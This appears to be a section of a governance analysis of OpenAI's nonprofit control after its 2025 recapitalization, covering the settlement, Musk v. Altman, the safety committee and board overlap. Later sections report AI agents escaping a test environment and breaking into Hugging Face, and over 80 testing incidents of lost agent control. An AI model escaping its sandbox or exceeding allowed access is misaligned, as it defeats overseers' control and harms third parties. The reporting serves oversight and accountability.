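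The separation has an advantage for the mission. If the nonprofit sold its ordinary shares, it would have money for grants, and its directors would have less financial reason to favor a quick release over a safe one. The warrant would still give them some reason to want OpenAI's share price to rise.

The nonprofit's ordinary shares also protect its control. Shareholders can remove a PBC director by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If the nonprofit votes its 26% against a removal, the other shareholders need about 90% of the remaining shares. Microsoft held around 27% after the recapitalization, so nobody could have removed a director over the nonprofit's objection without Microsoft's help. If the nonprofit had sold its shares, the other large investors could have removed a director without Microsoft. The nonprofit would still choose the replacements,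 but the directors it chose would know that shareholders, and not only the nonprofit, could remove them.

The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defense against Musk's takeover bid. Companies often use such rights to protect their founders from other shareholders. Not for Private Gain warned that if the nonprofit's directors were loyal mainly to the business, the Class N stock would similarly protect them by giving them more power than large investors such as Microsoft.

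The critics' argument that control has no price now applies mainly to the Class N stock. Under the California memorandum, the power to give it up belongs to the nonprofit's board:

- **The nonprofit's board** decides whether to relinquish the stock, "if ever". It does not need the consent of either attorney general under the memorandum.
- **The PBC and its other shareholders** cannot cancel the stock's special rights or weaken them without the nonprofit's written approval. They also need that approval to issue more Class N stock or, with an exception for the PBC's Class B stock, to create other shares that can vote in elections of directors.
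- **California's attorney general** must get at least 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control of the PBC or to an amendment that removes its sole right to appoint directors. Jennings secured a more general promise of advance notice of significant changes in governance.

The memorandum contains nothing about selling the Class N stock or about a price. To "relinquish" the stock could mean surrendering it to the PBC or transferring it to a buyer. Either would presumably change who controls the PBC, so the nonprofit would have to give notice. The notice must include all the material facts, and the 21 days do not begin until it does. The attorney general can also hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. But if he objects, he has to persuade a court that the directors would be breaching their duty.

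California's 1996 law on hospital sales requires the attorney general's consent, but the nonprofit that controls OpenAI only has to notify him three weeks in advance.

The board could also give up part of its control. The nonprofit's power to appoint directors and its veto over changes to the PBC's mission last only as long as it holds the Class N stock. The memorandum attaches no such condition to the SSC's authority or to the rule that directors consider only the mission on safety. The nonprofit could therefore sell the Class N stock and keep its power to halt releases, which would be close to the compromise Chan Loui once described as her ideal. But it would lose its veto over amendments to the PBC's certificate, which contains the safety rule. The SSC would also supervise a company whose directors it had no part in choosing.

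Under the memorandum, a public offering would not automatically end any of these rights, but Not for Private Gain asked OpenAI in September 2026 to confirm that the Class N powers and the SSC's contract would survive one. Investors who dislike the arrangement could press the nonprofit to give up its Class N stock before they buy shares, much as earlier investors asked for an end to nonprofit control.

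### How far the attorneys general accepted the argument

The attorneys general did not let OpenAI exchange control for shares. Delaware had hired the investment bank Moelis, which could have advised on a price for control, and OpenAI had been willing to give the nonprofit a large stake. But Jennings treated the nonprofit's control of the PBC as a separate aim from fair financial treatment, so more money would not have made up for a loss of control over safety. By September 2025 OpenAI was describing the deal in similar terms. Taylor (2025), in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC*, wrote that the nonprofit's control would be "paired with an equity stake", so the shares were no longer meant to replace it.

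This outcome fits the comparative version of the critics' argument, in which control is the nonprofit's best means of serving its purpose, but not the strict version, in which controlling the development of AGI is part of that purpose. Under the strict version, the directors would have had to ask a court to change the purpose before giving up management of the business or governance of AGI, but OpenAI completed the recapitalization without such a case. The board would also have no power to relinquish the Class N stock on its own, yet the memorandum lets the board make that decision.

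OpenAI should not read too much into that clause, though, because in the same document the nonprofit's directors agree that they must act to further the mission and that they owe duties to the public. The board has the power to decide whether to sell, but that does not make every sale lawful. A trustee with the power to sell a charity's building can still breach his duty by selling it to the wrong buyer.

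The nonprofit's purpose involves both preventing disasters and deciding who gets the benefits of AGI. In the settlement, it kept control over the first and accepted shares in place of most of its power over the second. This division is reasonable because money is much more useful for spreading benefits than for preventing a dangerous release. But neither attorney general explained the settlement this way, and some decisions, such as whether to sell AGI at all, involve both aims.

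Critics disagreed about what they had won. Not for Private Gain called the result a substantial improvement on the 2024 plan, but "still inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission". Lovely titled his article about the settlement *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*. Weissman of Public Citizen thought the nonprofit had kept nothing of value. He called its control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Whitmer told 80,000 Hours that the settlement was certainly better than the 2024 plan, harder to call a great deal compared with the old structure, and a bad deal compared with what OpenAI should have been.

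None of this is a legal ruling, and neither office published an opinion on whether a charity in OpenAI's position may sell control. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said he had obtained concessions to ensure "charitable assets are used for their intended purpose". His office agreed only not to object, on the condition that the information from OpenAI was accurate and complete. The memorandum does not affect anyone's rights in other transactions or lawsuits, and Bonta "expressly reserves all rights and waives none". A future attorney general could therefore accept the settlement and still oppose a sale of the Class N stock.

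An attorney general may also decline to object for reasons unrelated to the law, such as the cost of a long case against a rich opponent or the risk of losing it. California's memorandum opens with several paragraphs about jobs, tax revenue and economic growth, and OpenAI agreed to keep its headquarters in the state. These are ordinary concerns for an elected official, but under *Holt* they would not help a court decide whether the nonprofit was serving its own purpose. The attorney general had also declined to object in *Holt*, and the trustees could still sue.

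### Musk v. Altman

Musk's lawsuit gave a court a chance to examine the issue. Musk, who had donated $38 million in OpenAI's early years, accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business for their own gain. According to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, he sought money and asked the court to remove Altman from the board and undo OpenAI's for-profit status.

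Musk first asked, with Encode's support, for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped the restructuring until the trial. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused it on 4 March 2025 because she did not think he had shown that he was likely to win, as a plaintiff normally must. She offered him an early trial instead.

The refusal did not mean that the 2024 plan was lawful, just as the temporary order in the Hershey case did not mean that the trustees' sale was unlawful. Chan Loui thought the judge's order made matters worse for OpenAI. In *Emergency pod: Judge plants a legal time bomb under OpenAI*, an interview with 80,000 Hours, she said that if the judge thought an attorney general was failing to act for political reasons, the judge might appoint someone else to represent the public's interest. The plan could therefore still be challenged, even though Musk was the wrong person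 to do it.

The twelve former employees who filed a brief in April 2025 could support Musk's claims but not bring their own, because filing such a brief did not make them parties to the case. A few weeks later, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control, dropping the plan they had opposed. By the trial, Musk was mostly complaining about what OpenAI had already done. Even a complete victory for him might not have settled whether the nonprofit could sell control in the future.

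In January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers declined to end the case by summary judgment, which a judge grants when the important facts are not in dispute and one side must win on the law. She found enough evidence for a trial and sent the case to a jury, but did not decide whether Musk's account was right.

The trial began in late April. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had attached no conditions to his donations, that OpenAI had needed to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, and that he had waited too long to sue. On 18 May, after deliberating for two hours, the nine jurors agreed that he had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Their verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it the same day.

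Each of Musk's three claims had a different deadline. The American Bazaar reported that OpenAI had to show that the harm he complained of occurred before 5 August 2021 for the first claim, 5 August 2022 for the second and 14 November 2021 for the third. The first two dates are three and two years before Musk sued in August 2024, and the third is three years before he added Microsoft as a defendant. Gonzalez Rogers said so much evidence supported the jury's finding that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot".

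The verdict form, reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026), shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing. They did not decide whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust or whether anyone had breached it. Musk wrote afterward that Altman and Brockman had plainly stolen a charity and that the "only question is WHEN they did it". The jury did not find this, and its answers on timing do not show whether his claims would have succeeded if filed earlier.

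The verdict also would not much help anyone who wants to sell the nonprofit's remaining control. It concerned events that, in the jury's view, happened years before OpenAI proposed the 2024 plan. If the nonprofit agreed to sell its Class N stock in 2027, for example, the time limit for a lawsuit about that sale would not have begun in 2021.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, because the result set "a precedent to loot charities". This overstates its effect, since a jury's finding that one plaintiff sued too late does not bind other courts. The appeal would mainly concern whether the claims were late. If the appeal judges decided they were not, they would probably send the case back to Oakland for a decision on the remaining issues. They are therefore unlikely to rule on whether a charity can sell control, even if Musk wins the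 appeal.

### Who may sue over a charity's purpose

The law leaves lawsuits over a charity's purpose mainly to attorneys general, because otherwise anyone who disagreed with the charity's directors could sue them. In Delaware, the attorney general formally represents a charity's beneficiaries, and Jennings's office said that in this case they were "all of humanity".

A few other people can bring a case. Under *Holt*, a minority of a California charity's trustees can sue the majority, and a director of OpenAI's nonprofit could try to do the same. But that director would have to sue colleagues, most of whom also sit on the PBC's board. A private person can also sue in the state's name, but only if California's attorney general allows it.

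Donors usually cannot enforce the purpose of a gift unless they attached conditions or kept some right over the money, which is why OpenAI's lawyers stressed that Musk's donations had no strings attached. The verdict was about timing, so it left open whether a donor like Musk could win if he sued promptly. Few people could bring such a case, and OpenAI's early donors would have to show that a later sale of control violated the terms of their gifts.

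The recapitalization created another possible group of plaintiffs. Shareholders who together own at least 2% of a PBC can sue its directors for neglecting its public benefit. Whitmer thought such a suit against OpenAI would now have a better chance, because the PBC's certificate contains a definite rule about safety, while most certificates contain only a duty to balance interests. At a valuation of $852 billion, 2% of OpenAI is worth about $17 billion, so very few investors could sue. If OpenAI listed its shares on a stock exchange, the threshold under Delaware law would fall to $2 million worth of shares, which a moderately rich person who cared about the mission could buy.

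A shareholder could use this right to challenge the PBC's directors over an unsafe release. The right would be little help against a sale of the Class N stock, because the decision would be made by the nonprofit's directors, who answer to the attorneys general. The shareholders who could afford to sue might also welcome the sale.

Both attorneys general have said they will keep watching OpenAI. Jennings told the Financial Times in October 2025 that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". Aguilar and Bracy wrote in July 2026 that Bonta's office, in answer to a public records request, had confirmed it was investigating OpenAI. They did not say what the investigation was about. If the nonprofit's board ever decides to sell the Class N stock, these two offices will probably have to decide whether a judge hears the argument that no price is high enough.

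## Whether the control the nonprofit kept is used

Critics of the 2024 plan valued control because of what the nonprofit could do with it. If the directors never use it, selling it would do little harm to the mission. In the earlier example with invented numbers, control was worth as much as a $130 billion payment if it had a 1.3% chance of averting a $10 trillion loss. Suppose that chance would be 5% if the directors were certain to use their powers. Keeping control is then better than selling it only if the actual directors have at least a 26% chance of using those powers when it matters.

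### The dismissal of November 2023

The board has used its strongest power once, when it dismissed Altman in November 2023 despite Microsoft's obvious objection. It took him back within days, and several directors then resigned.

Leff saw the dismissal as the clearest evidence that the structure was legally proper, because directors with no money at stake had overruled a company that had invested billions. But the quick reversal made him ask whether the same structure could protect the mission. He acknowledged that the directors might simply have changed their minds about what was best for the nonprofit.

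Eldar and Ørberg were more pessimistic in their law review article *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* (2026). Microsoft had no vote on the nonprofit's board, but OpenAI depended on Microsoft for capital and business partnerships, and Microsoft could set up a competing business and hire OpenAI's employees. They wrote that a nonprofit's voting control may become "effectively meaningless" when the company depends this much on an outside investor.

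That goes further than the episode justifies. The threat worked because most of OpenAI's employees said they would leave, and controlling a company without its staff would have done little for the mission. Employees who would resign over the loss of a popular chief executive would probably not resign because a model came out a month late. Most of the powers the nonprofit kept in 2025, such as its right to halt a release, are milder than removing a chief executive.

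The crisis also changed who holds power. Public Citizen thinks OpenAI has functioned as a for-profit corporation at least since then. The later directors' conduct is therefore better evidence of what control is worth now.

### What the Safety and Security Committee has done

The best evidence that the nonprofit uses its control comes from Zico Kolter, chair of the Safety and Security Committee, who testified in *Musk v. Altman* on 12 May 2026. He said that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", and that on many other occasions its requests for more information before its final review had also delayed a release. He said nobody had pushed back.

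The testimony shows why counting formal orders would understate the committee's influence. Managers who expect hard questions have a reason to do more safety work before they submit a model. However, Not for Private Gain (2026) pointed out that the public doesn't know when or why the committee used its powers. Some of the delays may predate the 2025 recapitalization, since the board defined the committee's authority in September 2024. The lack of resistance could mean that managers respect the committee, or that its requests were easy to meet.

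In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it the same week. The committee has the final say on such releases, according to a TechCrunch report that InternetUA republished in Ukrainian, so it presumably allowed this one.

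CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided later that month not to release a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. The decision shows that OpenAI can put safety ahead of a release, but it is weaker evidence that the nonprofit uses its control. Managers may have held the model back on their own initiative, or because they expected the committee to refuse it. If they would be just as cautious without the committee, the nonprofit would lose little by giving up its veto.

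### Two boards with nearly the same members

Most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board. In January 2026 the two boards shared all but one member, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told the Chronicle that the two organizations were tied "not just at the hips but at the ankles". In July OpenAI added two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. Not for Private Gain noted that both men run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

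A director on both boards has to balance profit against the mission when the company sets its strategy, and then judge for the nonprofit whether the company has strayed. The settlement requires yearly training on these two sets of duties. The one advantage of shared directors is that they hear about the company's plans early, but the nonprofit could get the same information by sending observers, as it already does with Kolter.

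Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and the SSC on 9 September 2026, but did not get a seat on the company's board. He worked at OpenAI until 2021, where he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training chatbots. Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) reported that he joined while OpenAI faced renewed scrutiny over its safety procedures.

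Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, warned of a meaningful risk that AI could soon escape human control, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He said his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He wrote that outsiders should judge the company by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

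The settlement had required OpenAI to name, by late October, a second director who sat only on the nonprofit's board, but the company could have chosen someone far less outspoken than Christiano. His expertise should matter most on the SSC, which makes release decisions. On the full board, he and Kolter are two of eleven directors.

Their committee also seems short of staff. Its members are part-time, and Not for Private Gain found no public evidence in September that the nonprofit employed anyone to support its oversight of the company. The nonprofit had made its first full-time hires only in March, mostly to run its grant programs and general operations, and still had no chief executive. It has hired more staff this year, according to the *New York Times* article excerpted by Slashdot. The company must lend employees to the nonprofit under an agreement that OpenAI has not published. Those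 employees may hesitate to criticize managers they will later return to.

Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described a narrower role for the nonprofit at the same trial. Asked whether it had staff for AI safety research, he said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". On its website, the OpenAI Foundation likewise presents three grant programs as the way it is advancing its mission. Taylor was answering a question about research, so his answer doesn't prove he had forgotten the SSC. Still, a nonprofit that makes grants while the company handles safety is close to what OpenAI proposed in 2024.

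### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI did not realize that its models were responsible until after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs in the preceding weeks but let the tests continue. Not for Private Gain argued that the nonprofit had kept full control over exactly this kind of decision. OpenAI has said that the SSC would oversee its investigation of the attack, but not whether it told the committee about the earlier failures. TechCrunch noted in September that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents.

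Either the committee knew about the warning signs and failed to use its power when that power was most needed, or it did not know and had no chance to act. The second explanation would fit Kolter's description in court of a committee that reviews models shortly before release. A review at that stage comes too late to prevent harm during testing. To prevent such harm, the committee would need its own staff inside the company or a rule that managers must report such failures at once.

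Some employees still see the committee as the place to take a complaint. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, the three wrote to the SSC and two other bodies because these held "oversight responsibility for safety". Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, said the dismissals had left former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work openly with outside experts. This is one side of an employment dispute, but a part-time committee relies heavily on employees willing to bring it bad news, so it has good reason to look into the charge.

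### How critics graded the first year

In September 2026, before Christiano's appointment, Not for Private Gain rated OpenAI on 20 commitments from the settlement. It found that OpenAI had kept five and presumed that it was keeping eight more, mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise. It listed three as potentially broken and one as only partly kept, and could not yet judge the other three. These are the ratings that bear most directly on control:

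| Commitment | Rating in September 2026 | Known developments since |
|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit can appoint and remove the company's directors | Compliant | None |
| The SSC can require safety measures or halt a release | Compliant | None |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | Potentially noncompliant | California sued over OpenAI's testing |
| The company gives the nonprofit the staff and resources it needs | Potentially noncompliant | None |
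| Most of the company's directors are independent | Potentially noncompliant | None |
| A second director sits only on the nonprofit's board | To be determined | Christiano joined |
| The company reports publicly each year on its progress toward the mission | To be determined | No sign of a report by early December |

The nonprofit has the formal powers that the attorneys general secured for it, and the doubts are about whether it can use them well. The phrase "potentially noncompliant" is cautious. The Hugging Face attack does not prove that any director put profit ahead of the mission, because careful people also make mistakes.

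The missing annual report would have been OpenAI's best chance to answer these doubts. It was due around the end of October 2026, a year after the recapitalization. Not for Private Gain had asked OpenAI to use the report to explain when the SSC had delayed models, what staff and money the committee had, and whether it had reviewed OpenAI's Pentagon contract. Not for Private Gain also asked whether the nonprofit's board had its own lawyers.

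A second assessment, the *OpenAI Report Card*, appeared in October 2026. The coalition EyesOnOpenAI apparently published it, since the authors mention a letter they sent to California's attorney general in May, and the coalition wrote to him that month. They concluded that OpenAI had met "the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent". They thought the plan had never been realistic, because the same people were supposed to both protect the mission and raise the company's value.

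The report card also lists directors' outside business interests, many of which became public through *Musk v. Altman*. About two months after the settlement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares. Altman's stakes in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI are worth more than $2 billion. *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* (Russell, 2026) reports that the coalition had already asked for an investigation of the Cerebras deal. OpenAI can reply that Altman is the only director who works for the company, but a director who owns part of a supplier may gain when OpenAI expands quickly, even without owning OpenAI shares.

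### California's lawsuit

Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents, naming both the nonprofit and the company as defendants (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

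OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The grounds cited on the complaint's first page are California's laws on unfair business practices and public nuisances, neither of which concerns a charity's duty to its purpose. In the introduction, Bonta refers to the nonprofit and the company together as "OpenAI" and does not say what the nonprofit's directors did wrong. Even if he wins, the court may never decide whether the directors neglected the mission.

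Bonta's allegations could still matter in a later case about the charity. He blames the attack on a culture that put growth and fast development ahead of safety. If he can prove that, either the company's directors broke the rule that they must consider only the mission when deciding safety issues, or managers made the important decisions without them. Bonta also quotes a warning of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". He attributes it to current and former employees, but the words are Christiano's, from when he joined the nonprofit's board.

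Bonta has asked the court to make OpenAI change its practices, give up any profits from them, and pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. But he is also responsible for protecting the nonprofit's assets, and any penalty it pays would leave less for its mission. He is asking a judge for safety measures that the SSC already had the power to require, which suggests that either the committee had not required enough or Bonta did not want to rely on it.

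### Independence from investors

Eldar and Ørberg offer a way to judge which of these weaknesses matter most. They distinguish two reasons for a nonprofit to control a business. Some nonprofits, such as the foundations that control Rolex and Novo Nordisk, want income to spend on charitable work. Others want the business itself to serve a social purpose. For the second group, the main danger is that the business will pursue profit instead, and outside investors increase that danger.

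OpenAI belonged to the second group before October 2025. Eldar and Ørberg thought the recapitalization seemed to move it toward the first, since it removed the limits on investors' profits and gave the nonprofit shares to fund its grants. This fits how Taylor described the nonprofit in court, but not the SSC's powers. OpenAI now has some features of both groups.

They recommend that the nonprofit's directors be independent of anyone with a financial interest in the business, which no country's law yet requires. They are less worried about donors, who usually want the mission to succeed. By this standard, OpenAI's overlapping boards are a serious weakness even if none of the shared directors owns OpenAI stock, because on the company's board those directors must consider shareholders' interests. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has a fully independent board, according to the Chronicle, although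 it exists mainly to give money away and so needs independence less than OpenAI's nonprofit does.

Taylor has defended the close connection by arguing that the nonprofit's shares gain value as the company succeeds, which pays for more charitable work. That argument makes sense for a foundation that wants income, but less sense for one that may have to stop a profitable release.

Independent directors would not solve the whole problem. Eldar and Ørberg point out that the 2023 board was formally independent but gave way to Microsoft. OpenAI still needs large amounts of outside capital, so investors could put similar pressure on a better board.

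In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, written for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, Lévesque (2026) compared Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. She concluded that all of them "ultimately move to the beat of the market", whatever their legal structure. If that is always true, the nonprofit's control does very little for the mission. But OpenAI gave up revenue when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and Kolter's committee has delayed other models. Nobody has yet seen the committee refuse something the company's survival depended on.

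### Enforcement or sale

Supporters of nonprofit control argue that if the directors use that control badly, the attorneys general should make them use it properly. In May EyesOnOpenAI (2026) asked Bonta to revisit the settlement because of evidence from the Musk trial. Not for Private Gain calls for the nonprofit to have a chief executive who knows how to oversee an AI company, and for the SSC to have publicly reported resources.

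In the invented example from the start of this section, if the directors have only a 20% chance of using their powers when it matters, control is worth $100 billion to the mission, and they should accept an offer of $130 billion. If better staff and stricter supervision raised that chance to 40%, control would be worth $200 billion, and they should reject that offer. A weak record of using those powers is therefore a reason to sell only if it would be hard to improve.

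There is some evidence that it can be fixed. Christiano is on the board because the attorneys general set a deadline for a second independent director. That condition was easy to check, but it is much harder for an outsider to tell whether the SSC asked the right questions about a model. Bonta complains that OpenAI has answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If OpenAI can withhold the details of security incidents from a state investigation, enforcing a duty of good judgment will be even harder.

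European supervisors have stronger powers. Eldar and Ørberg describe authorities that can demand information from a foundation and remove directors who neglect its purpose, but cannot overrule the business decisions of the company it owns. They expect such supervision to work best when a business has largely abandoned its mission, so a board that merely asks too few questions could escape it.

Public Citizen, which has long wanted OpenAI to pay the value of the nonprofit's control to new charities, draws the opposite conclusion from the same weakness. In Public Citizen's *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission*, Weissman suggested that such a payment might be how OpenAI could "finally deliver". That could work only if the money did not go to the existing board, because otherwise the nonprofit would give up its control and still have the same weakness.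 Catherine Bracy of EyesOnOpenAI told the Chronicle that the nonprofit was "a glorified corporate social responsibility program", whether it spent $50 million or $50 billion.

Enforcement may also be too slow. Musk's lawsuit took 21 months to reach a verdict. Christiano says OpenAI has predicted that AI might be able to do all of its research within 18 months, and his own estimate ranges from several months to several years. A sale would not avoid this problem, because new charities would need time to hire people and find good uses for the money. The quickest remedy is for the directors to use the powers they already have, and they could start by giving the SSC its own staff.
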